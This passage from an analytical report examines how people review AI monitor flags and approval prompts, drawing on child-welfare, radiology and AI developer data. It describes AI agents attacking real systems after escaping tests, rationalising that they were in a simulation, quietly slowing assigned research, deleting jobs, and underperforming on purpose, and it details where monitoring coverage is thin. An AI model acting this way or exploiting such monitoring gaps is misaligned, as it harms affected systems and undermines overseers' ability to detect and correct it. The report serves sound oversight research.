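After the tool was introduced, workers still sent about 45% of cases for investigation, but they chose different cases. Among cases whose recalculated score was high enough for the mandatory label, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% to 71%. Neither policy nor the kinds of calls appeared to change at the time, so the tool probably caused much of the rise, though a before-and-after comparison cannot prove it.

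Workers also often departed from wrong scores. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, but only around 30% of the other cases in that range. They were less consistent when the tool overstated the risk, and were clearly less likely to investigate those cases only when the displayed score was among the highest. They sent 66% of all cases with a mandatory label for investigation, and 57% of those labeled by mistake.

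The 57% is still higher than the overall rate of 45%, so the mistaken label may have led to some needless investigations. But a case that came close to getting the label was probably riskier than average anyway, so the difference does not measure the label's effect.

The workers could have made many of the same decisions without spotting the errors, or even looking at the score, because the phone call and the family's records often pointed towards the recalculated score. The fault was also unusually easy to work around. It replaced real history with zeros in the tool's calculations, but workers could still read that history in the records system.

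The recalculated scores are also imperfect because they used later records, in which some details, such as which adult was the suspected perpetrator, had changed since the call. If an investigation added information that raised the recalculated score, the worker who ordered the investigation would wrongly appear to have corrected an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores less than the database fault did.

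The investigation results suggest that many of the workers' departures from the score were sensible. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the rest. But there is no such record for the cases that workers closed, so a worker's mistaken trust in a low score would be hard to detect unless somebody reported the family again.

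### Why wrong scores misled radiologists more

Wrong AI ratings misled radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The call workers seem to have done much better, but the two results are not directly comparable. The radiologists chose among several categories, while the call workers made a yes-or-no decision, and the experimenters had deliberately built up the radiologists' trust in the AI.

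The most important difference is probably that the call workers had extra information. They knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use, and could consult the records that the tool had misread. The radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly rated. A reviewer who reads only a monitor's summary would be worse off than either group, because the summary would leave out any detail that the monitor missed. With access to the full transcript, the changed code and the engineer who set the task, the reviewer would be in a position more like the call workers'.

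Experience may have helped too. The call workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Habits can change even among people who learned without AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects lung clots. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or started checking less carefully. Patients' death rates did not change, but a modest rise in mistakes might not show up in those figures.

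Freedom to disagree does not seem to be enough. Dratsch's radiologists could have disagreed with the AI ratings, and Boston's inspectors used their freedom to skip restaurants that may well have been dirtier than the ones they visited. People can also use it unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offences.

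The call workers' tool showed a score with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had listed the facts behind each score, workers might have noticed the false zeros. But they might also have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records, making the fault harder to catch. A monitor's summary could have either effect on a reviewer.

The type of judgement may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found people following wrong machine advice in diagnosis, where the answer can in principle be found, and ignoring good advice in forecasting, where some error is unavoidable. The call workers and restaurant inspectors were both partly forecasting. A transcript reviewer is mostly diagnosing, because the agent has already acted. If the pattern holds, reviewers are more likely than these workers were to accept a monitor's wrong score.

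## What AI developers report about their own review queues

People who review AI transcripts see little except what the monitors pass on, whereas a restaurant inspector can notice a dirty kitchen that no algorithm has ranked. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much their monitors pass on. These figures are more direct evidence about AI oversight than evidence from hospitals or search engines, although each company chose what to count and publish.

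### From 100,000 flags to 50 transcripts

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which accompanied the April release of the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the company monitors the agents its staff use. One monitor receives only what the agent writes, including its reasoning. Another also receives the prompt, which contains the agent's instructions and the earlier steps of its task. The monitors cover most staff, but the share of traffic they check varies widely by type.

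| Traffic | What the monitor sees | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | 100% |
| Other outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Anything the output-only monitor flags | Prompt and output | 100% |
| Actions by agents running on the most common software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
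| All traffic | Prompt and output | An extra 0.02% |

If a monitor samples each action independently at a rate of 25%, it reads at least one action from 99.7% of transcripts that contain 20 actions. At a rate of 0.2%, it reads at least one action from only about 4% of them.

The output-only monitor flags 1.2% of the traffic it reads, and the prompt-reading monitor flags 1%. A second AI stage then filters out common kinds of false alarm, which removes 95% of the prompt-reading monitor's flags. A summarising tool like the one Sumers and colleagues built picks the most concerning of the remaining cases and sends a researcher about 30 summaries a week. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week across both monitors.

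The next table combines these percentages with the weekly total of flags that Pistillo and colleagues report. It is only a rough guide, because some figures may count single steps and others whole transcripts.

| Stage | Transcripts a week | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors flag | 100,000 | About 1% of what they read |
| Filter keeps | 5,000 | 5% |
| People read | 50 | 1% |

A bad transcript that survives the filter must therefore still rank in roughly the top 1% of what remains for anyone to read it. Because people read so few, recall within budget depends heavily on how well the summarising tool orders those 5,000 cases. Anthropic's tests provide much more evidence about the monitors than about that ordering.

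A more sensitive monitor can make each flag less likely to be reviewed by a person. After the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic switched the prompt-reading monitor to a version that reasons before it gives a verdict. The new version flagged 100% of invented dangerous transcripts, up from 92%, but only 5 of 7 real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour, down from 6. It also flagged 1% of ordinary traffic, up from 0.3%. Unless people began reading about three times as many transcripts, each flagged transcript was about a third as likely to be read as before.

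### The same review budget in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the period to mid-July and updates the account of internal monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, lists the same sampling rates as in April. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had become the prompt-reading monitor, and about half of the text from the most common agent software passed through it at some point. Researchers were still reading about 50 transcripts a week.

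According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened in traffic that monitors sampled at 0.2%. Published at the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in the tests that the company and its partners run on new models. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but it generally had AI systems review only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. It has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents. That will produce more flags, so people will read a smaller share of them if the review budget stays near 50.

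Outsiders have had little chance to check these figures. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, call their assessment relatively lightweight in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

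### Five planted transcripts

Anthropic has run one small test of whether bad transcripts get past the filter. Its staff had written five transcripts in a simulated-attack exercise, and the current monitor flagged all five. When Anthropic added them to a day's ordinary traffic, the filter and summarising tool surfaced four.

Four out of five is 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99.5%. The result is consistent with a filter that misses anywhere from one bad transcript in 200 to nearly three in four. If Anthropic had planted 100 transcripts and 80 had surfaced, the interval would have run from 71% to 87%.

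The filter is probably still worth having. Suppose that 100 of the week's 100,000 flags are truly bad. Someone who read 50 random flags a week would find 0.05 bad transcripts on average, or about one every five months. If the filter keeps 80 of the 100 and cuts the total to 5,000, the same person would find 0.8 a week. Even at the bottom of the confidence interval, they would find about 0.3.

It is less clear what the test shows about the last selection, from 5,000 cases to 50. If "surfaced" means that a researcher would have seen the summaries, the four planted cases must have ranked very high, because thirty summaries a week is only four to six a day. If it means only that the cases passed the filter, researchers might still not have read them.

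The confidence interval also accounts only for chance. People wrote these five transcripts to imitate an attack, and real misbehaviour may be harder or easier to recognise. Anthropic did not run a similar test on flags from the output-only monitor. It also regularly changes the filters without measuring how many bad transcripts the new versions miss, so the filters may have performed differently a month after they surfaced four of the five test transcripts.

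### Deletions that never reached the queue

The same update describes two real cases in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs from a computing cluster. The monitor flagged the deletions, but the pipeline did not bring either case to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the filter concentrates on a few high-risk kinds of behaviour. The update assesses risks such as sabotaging safety research, hiding weaknesses in code, and a model copying itself out of the company. Accidental deletion is not one of these, although Anthropic would have liked the pipeline to surface both cases.

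Patients in the simulated queue of brain scans waited longer if they had a kind of bleeding that no AI system was designed to detect. In Anthropic's queue, people will almost certainly never read a case that the filter rates as unimportant.

The pipeline surfaced several of the most dangerous things Mythos Preview did, along with some instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. However, these successes and failures are not enough to calculate the pipeline's recall. Someone must have learned of the mass deletions another way, and those are easy to notice because people lose their work, but quieter cases that the filter dropped may never have been found.

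Another deletion in the August report was never flagged. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use nobody logged or monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs, and the damage alerted people. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a monitoring record. Because there was no transcript to rank, better ranking would have made no difference.

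A review queue can miss a whole category of traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors who rate Anthropic's models used them for eleven months without the usual classifiers for biological weapons. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so no flags from that traffic went to review. Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations with another model, which flagged 62 that were not part of authorised testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. During the eleven months, though, reviewers could not tell from the lack of flags whether the traffic contained problems.

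### Three days of normal scores

People can also miss a problem because scores and summaries give them no reason to open the underlying record. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the August report, describes an experiment in which several Claude agents with a shared notebook searched for training data that looked harmless but would make a model misbehave. Researchers rarely dealt with the agents directly and followed the work mainly through automated scores, summaries, and the data the agents produced.

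One agent began to doubt that it should be doing this work, even though it recognised the task as legitimate research. It decided to stop looking for new methods and only polish the existing ones, and wrote this in the notebook. Other agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected and opened the notebook.

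The agents had explained plainly what they were doing in a notebook that the researchers could have read at any time. This resembles Agarwal and Sen's experiment, in which people opened fewer websites when an AI summary appeared above the search results. But there was no comparison group of researchers without scores or summaries, and such a group might not have opened the notebook any sooner. Three days is also fairly quick for a change that did no immediate damage.

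The scores measured data quality, and the agents were still producing decent data. A monitor that scores how suspicious each action is could miss the same problem, since an agent that refines an old method does nothing suspicious at any single step.

### The search that missed a fourth incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment, and Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company identified roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search them because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

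The agent's search found three incidents, which Anthropic reported on July 30. In each, Claude was told during a partner company's test that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open, and Claude attacked real computer systems. One incident involved four runs, so the three incidents accounted for 6 of the 141,000 transcripts. The search was far more effective than reading 50 transcripts at random, which would have had about a 0.2% chance of finding any of the six.

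The search was incomplete, however. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress listed the questions that Anthropic had not fully answered, including whether it could now affirm that there were only three incidents. Nothing in the search's results had raised doubts about it. Anthropic found the gap in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, when it came across a set that the search had missed, from runs that also had internet access. One of these transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

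Anthropic then cast a much wider net, as the next table shows.

| Step | Transcripts | What did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Look for signs of internet access, such as web addresses | 481 million | An automated scan |
| Review the transcripts with such signs | 9.2 million | Claude |
| Incidents at least as serious as the first four | No new ones | |

The scan kept 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total. At 50 a week, people would need about 3,500 years to read them, so the conclusion that there were no more serious incidents depends almost entirely on Claude's review. The sweep did find all four known incidents again, which is some reassurance. But four is a small number, and the people who designed the sweep already knew what those incidents looked like. The sweep might be more likely to miss a different kind of incident.

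Anthropic also tested whether its newer offline monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The monitors would have caught two and missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 outside systems installed it.

### What people did with the cases they saw

People can still misjudge the transcripts that reach them. In its July 30 report, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's staff took this as evidence of what Claude believed.

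Anthropic changed its view after further analysis. In the Mythos 5 case, it reran the model from points in the middle of the transcript and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real did not change the model's behaviour much, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks that Claude's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it carry on with the task, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said about itself. The staff who wrote the earlier report had the full transcripts and knew that something had gone wrong. An ordinary reviewer, with a summary and a few minutes, would probably find the agent's own explanation harder to discount.

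Reviewers at Anthropic have also dismissed correct flags. Automated monitors check the company's training environments, the tasks on which it trains its models, for faults such as allowing a model to pass by cheating. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and a person had to rule on each flagged one. According to Anthropic, flawed environments stayed in training longer because reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives.

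The episode is one of the few published cases of people overseeing AI wrongly dismissing flags. Anthropic does not say how many flags the reviewers dismissed or what share of those dismissals were wrong, so they are hard to compare with doctors who override drug alerts. Overload may have contributed, since flags were arriving faster than people could deal with them. The reviewers might equally have been careful but unfamiliar with the tasks. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with the people who built the environments. Stricter rules should reduce wrong dismissals, but each flag will take longer to close.

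During a month-long change freeze that began in April, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for training. It reinstated them only after they were fixed, which removed the pressure to clear flags quickly.

Escalated findings may not be investigated thoroughly either. When a researcher at Anthropic finds strange behaviour in a transcript, staff report it on the company's internal chat system and decide how much effort to spend on it. Anthropic is more likely to put a large team on a major problem than on a rare one with no clear path to serious harm. It has not evaluated how well these investigations catch a misaligned model. A better queue might achieve little if the next step is slow or selective, as in the English trial of chest X-rays.

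### Human reading and automated audits

Anthropic also tests its oversight on models it has deliberately made misaligned. Auditing is easier in some ways than judging a single transcript, because the auditor examines a whole model and can question it as often as they like. But the exercises give some idea of what people add to automated tools.

In one exercise, an automated auditor working alone examined ten models that had been instructed to behave in odd ways, and it identified the odd behaviour in seven. One of the three it missed quietly underperformed at research, which looks much like ordinary weakness. The agents with the shared notebook did something similar, and it took a person to notice.

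Another exercise used four models that Anthropic had trained to be subtly misaligned. The automated audit scored each as less well aligned than a comparison model, but staff learned what was wrong by reading the results. In a brief reading, they found deception in all four that would have triggered a major investigation in a real product. They also found milder problems in all four comparison models, which Anthropic attributes to how it had trained them.

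For an audit in 2026, Anthropic trained three models to undermine the company and mixed them with two harmless ones. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not accuse either of the others. Judging each model by a coin toss would produce that result one time in 32. The three models had no training in hiding their aims, so they were probably easier to catch than a model trying to hide them would be. Because the person and the agent worked together, the result does not show how either would have done alone.

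To check the AI systems that monitored Mythos Preview's training and graded its behaviour, researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose at random, by keyword search, or by other methods that did not depend on scores. They did not find many important problems that the systems had missed. This is useful evidence against frequent failures but not against rare ones. Suppose the researchers read for 30 hours at 10 minutes per transcript and drew a third of the transcripts, or 60, at random. A problem that affects 1 transcript in 100 would have a 55% chance of not appearing in any of those 60.

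### OpenAI's alerts and the numbers both companies leave out

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it had monitored tens of millions of agent transcripts over five months, producing about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. That is about 46 alerts a week, close to the 50 transcripts that people read at Anthropic.

The similarity between the two figures may mean little, because OpenAI's counts alerts at one level of severity, whereas Anthropic's counts what people read after several rounds of selection. If OpenAI monitored 20 million transcripts, it raised one such alert for every 20,000, while Anthropic's monitors flag about 1 in 100. This difference may arise because one company counts at a later stage than the other, rather than because OpenAI's agents behave better or its monitor is less sensitive. Readers also can't tell from 1,000 alerts whether there were 1,100 bad transcripts or 10,000.

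OpenAI's system has since grown more elaborate. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response: probes that read a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits its current internal traffic.

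More layers can spare people many false alarms, but each layer can also miss bad transcripts. If each of four layers passes on 90% of the bad transcripts it receives, 66% reach a person. If that person recognises 70% of those, as the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study did with cancers in the clinic, the company acts on 46% of all the bad transcripts, whereas a developer that tested only one layer would report 90%.

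GovAI's criticism of both companies concerns this gap. It wants developers to publish the share that reaches a person (66% in the example) and the share that is escalated (70%). Anthropic's result of four out of five is limited evidence of the first share, covering one monitor and one day. The second share matters just as much, because without it nobody can tell whether few escalations mean that the agents behaved well or that reviewers did not recognise what they read.

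Figures on how well one AI system agrees with another are no substitute for these numbers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method Anthropic uses to look for misuse by customers. After each reply, Claude assesses the conversation, gives it a priority score for human review and explains the assessment in one sentence. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier rated high priority.

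The comparison uses the classifier as its standard, so it does not count a harmful conversation as a miss if both systems overlooked it. The older methods must have overlooked some, since self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that they had not identified. The percentages also don't measure how many of the conversations a person went on to read, or whether the one-sentence explanation helped that person judge them correctly.

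Independent evaluators could collect the missing numbers if developers gave them access. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that evaluators work inside a developer and test six claims about its monitoring, beginning with the claim that the monitors cover every internal use of its models. The evaluation group Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of this approach with OpenAI. Starting with coverage makes sense given Anthropic's experience, because no test of the filters would have revealed the contractors' conversations or the unlogged agent's deletions.

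## Studies of people who check AI output and approve AI actions

Developers have published little about how well their reviewers judge flagged transcripts. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who approve an agent's actions as it works or who check an AI model's output. Most of this evidence dates from 2026. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. Unlike transcript reviewers, people who approve actions usually set the task themselves and want the agent to finish it.

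### What a 97% approval rate means

A fixed rule usually determines which actions a coding agent asks permission for. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked by default before running a command or changing a file, though users could turn off the prompts for particular commands or altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports 93%.

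Like the override rate for drug alerts, an approval rate does not measure how careful people are. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who rejects only that one approves 99.9% of requests, and a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. At an approval rate of 97%, users reject 30 requests in 1,000, so most of the requests they reject must be harmless ones they disliked for other reasons. The rise from 93% to 97% could mean that the agent makes better requests, users read them less, or different people now use it.

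Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and suggests that users examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but a plan also contains more for users to disagree with.

A high approval rate could mean that the requests were safe, or that people approved them out of habit or fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests tracking how long people spend on each decision and whether they catch planted errors. The table shows the results to expect under each explanation.

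| Measurement | Requests are mostly safe | Approval is a habit | People are tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous requests | People catch most of them | People miss most of them, even when fresh | People miss more as the session goes on, and fewer after a break |
| Time spent on a request | Longer when the request is riskier | Short whatever the risk | Falls during the session |

### One dangerous command per session

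Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what the test measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command, so people do not approve most requests only because the requests are safe.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By then, they rejected dangerous commands barely more often than ordinary users reject requests of any kind. Fatigue or a habit formed during the session could explain the fall. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Even the early rate is low, which suggests that most testers never read the prompts closely. However, they were not working on their own projects, and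 developers who could lose their own files might take more care.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier behind "auto mode", in which an AI model decides whether to block each action.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. If the tester could also have blocked commands, the total would have risen to only 89.6%. Anthropic was testing its own product, and these commands were unusually obvious.

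Real cases are harder to catch. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. Its first stage missed only 6.6% of these cases but flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. Its second stage re-examined the flagged actions, which cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic's offline monitors also pass their flags through a second filter, which could increase missed cases by a similar amount.

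### What developers report

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and 107 answered survey questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. About 77% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

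The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. They would probably have caught far more if they had behaved as these practitioners describe. The two groups may differ, but the eye-tracking experiments also showed that people judge their own attention poorly.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, for instance by wiping a drive or leaking a password. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not show enough for the user to judge the action. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Six reports involved both problems.

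In most of these 105 cases, therefore, nobody was looking. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often either problem occurs, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a mistake they caught. Some reports also describe a weakness that had not yet harmed anyone.

### Defects that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts at these two tasks. In 79% of the attempts where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

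People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent checking.

In two other tasks, the code visibly failed its checks. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of the 24 cases where it came in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 where a task with correct code came in between. This could mean that a failure makes people alert only briefly, much as food inspectors cite more violations just after inspecting a bad restaurant. But the 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, people did no better after a visible failure (40%) than before one (39%).

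Showing people more of what led up to an action seems to help them judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to each approve or reject 12 actions, half of which were unsafe. In one case, a user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file it built from raw invoices. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

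| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

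Most of the improvement came from adding information. Chance could explain the difference between the last two rows, and Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance. Half of the actions were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to be suspicious. The statements were always correct in this experiment, but the software meant to produce them missed about 11% of violations in a separate test.

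A better display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt surer of their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A developer who judged the interface only by speed or reviewers' confidence would have missed this.

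### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity*, by a Google DeepMind team (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), compared ways of presenting an AI model's judgement to the people who check it. Online workers and an AI model judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The model was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right 80.6% of the time.

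The model judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. Its confidence was 62% or lower for 280 sentences. People were more accurate than the model on these (71.3% against 60.5%), so using their votes there and the model's judgement everywhere else raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This way of choosing cases cannot correct mistakes that the model makes confidently. The published percentages imply that the model was wrong about roughly 111 of the 280 sentences passed to people and about 125 of the 1,638 it kept, so more than half of its mistakes were in sentences that people would not have checked. The equivalent in a review queue is a bad transcript that the monitor confidently scores as harmless.

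In the next round, separate groups of workers judged the uncertain sentences with different kinds of help. One group saw only the web searches the model ran and the passages it picked out. When the model was right, these workers were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When the model was wrong, they did no worse than workers without help (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

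Workers who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the model was right, at about 86%, but significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong. A verdict with only a confidence score also misled people, even though the score for these sentences was never much above 60%. Only evidence without a verdict clearly improved overall accuracy.

With that help, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may account for part of the gain, because some workers had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% without the help, because people had improved so much. By then, showing the evidence made no clear difference, and showing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together made people less accurate.

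A monitor could similarly show reviewers the lines that raised its suspicion score and withhold the score until they have decided. This may not work as well for transcripts. People can look up a fact on the web, but deciding whether an agent had a good reason to disable a log may depend on the agent's explanation. Anthropic withholds that explanation from its auto-mode classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Adding the agent's messages and tool outputs made the classifier worse at catching real cases.

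### Should people approve every action?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities people need to do it well. Agents produce more than anyone can follow and keep asking for approval, so people begin to approve without thinking. They also do less of the underlying work and gradually lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train agents on these careless approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever is easiest to approve, such as confident summaries that hide a problem.

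The planted-command test supports the first part of this argument, because people in it approved dangerous actions. The training loop is a hypothesis, and the claim about lost skill rests mainly on analogy with older kinds of automation, on medical research, and on studies of people using chatbots.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that judging a web page is much easier than authorising one step of a plan that is still unfolding. Two experiments partly support the objection. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, after participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 hidden defects, up from 10 of 36. The fact-checkers also improved with practice. But both groups practised only briefly, and neither result shows what years of delegating work would do.

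Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, would keep people involved but ask them about fewer actions. They found that 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems ask users to approve actions as they arise. They argue that people remain necessary because only users know what they meant, but they want software to settle the clear cases and people to decide the risky or ambiguous ones. Their evidence that frequent prompts fail comes largely from browser security warnings, so it too applies to AI agents only by analogy.

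Current products seldom offer this middle course. Michael and Roesner (*How Agents Ask for Permission*, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an opaque automatic reviewer they had little control over. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that prompts the user only about sensitive files and holds all other changes for one review at the end. In their tests, agents noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks, leaving the user to catch it in the other three. The defects that Dissanayake's participants missed suggest that users would often miss this damage too.

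Both sides recommend limiting which actions need approval and grouping related ones for review. But Mitchell and colleagues doubt that better software is enough, and want employers to add breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the work without AI.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested selective prompts directly. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

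| Who decided which actions needed approval | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: people saw every action | 18 | 59.6% |
| An AI model | 10 | 53.9% |
| Rules that each person had set | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The AI model passed all seven unrequested actions on to people and removed only harmless ones. People then spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, but blocked no more of the unrequested actions. The difference between 59.6% and 53.9% could easily be due to chance. People who set their own rules mostly chose to be asked each time, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. That comparison is less reliable, because Yan did not assign everyone in that group at random.

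Some approvals may also have been sensible. For example, 88% of the people who saw every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had requested the call, but few people would object to it.

Selective prompts catch more bad actions only if this holds:

share the filter passes on × share people then catch > share people catch when they see everything

In Yan's experiment, the first term was 100%, so only better judgement could have raised the catch rate, and judgement did not improve. With a filter that missed 17%, the 53.9% catch rate would have fallen to about 45%. The testers who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands started from a much lower rate. With the same filter, they would need to catch only about 17% of the dangerous commands it showed them to do better than before.

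Selection therefore helps most where people have nearly stopped reading. Yan's participants had little reason to stop reading, because eighteen prompts are probably too few to tire anyone and 39% of them already concerned unrequested actions. Selection does better in Turan's reviewer-capacity model because Turan assumes that people tire.

Anthropic now lets the classifier make most of these decisions but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may well do this better than Anthropic's testers did in the planted-command test, because they would see fewer prompts and a mistake would have consequences for them. The test cannot show whether they would, since the testers had nothing at stake and saw the dangerous command among dozens of routine ones.

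## Ways to check below the top of the list

Even with a good monitor, a careful reviewer learns nothing about the transcripts that nobody opens. Lawyers, tax agencies and airports have the same problem, and they routinely check for what their usual selection misses.

### Sampling the discarded pile

In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over its relevant documents, which may be a few thousand among millions of emails. Software picks out the documents that look relevant, and lawyers read those and discard the rest unread. To estimate what they missed, lawyers can run an elusion test, which means reading a random sample of the discarded documents to estimate what share are relevant. Courts sometimes order this test. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes an American judge who required a sample of about 2,400 documents, although the defendants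 argued that this would be costly.

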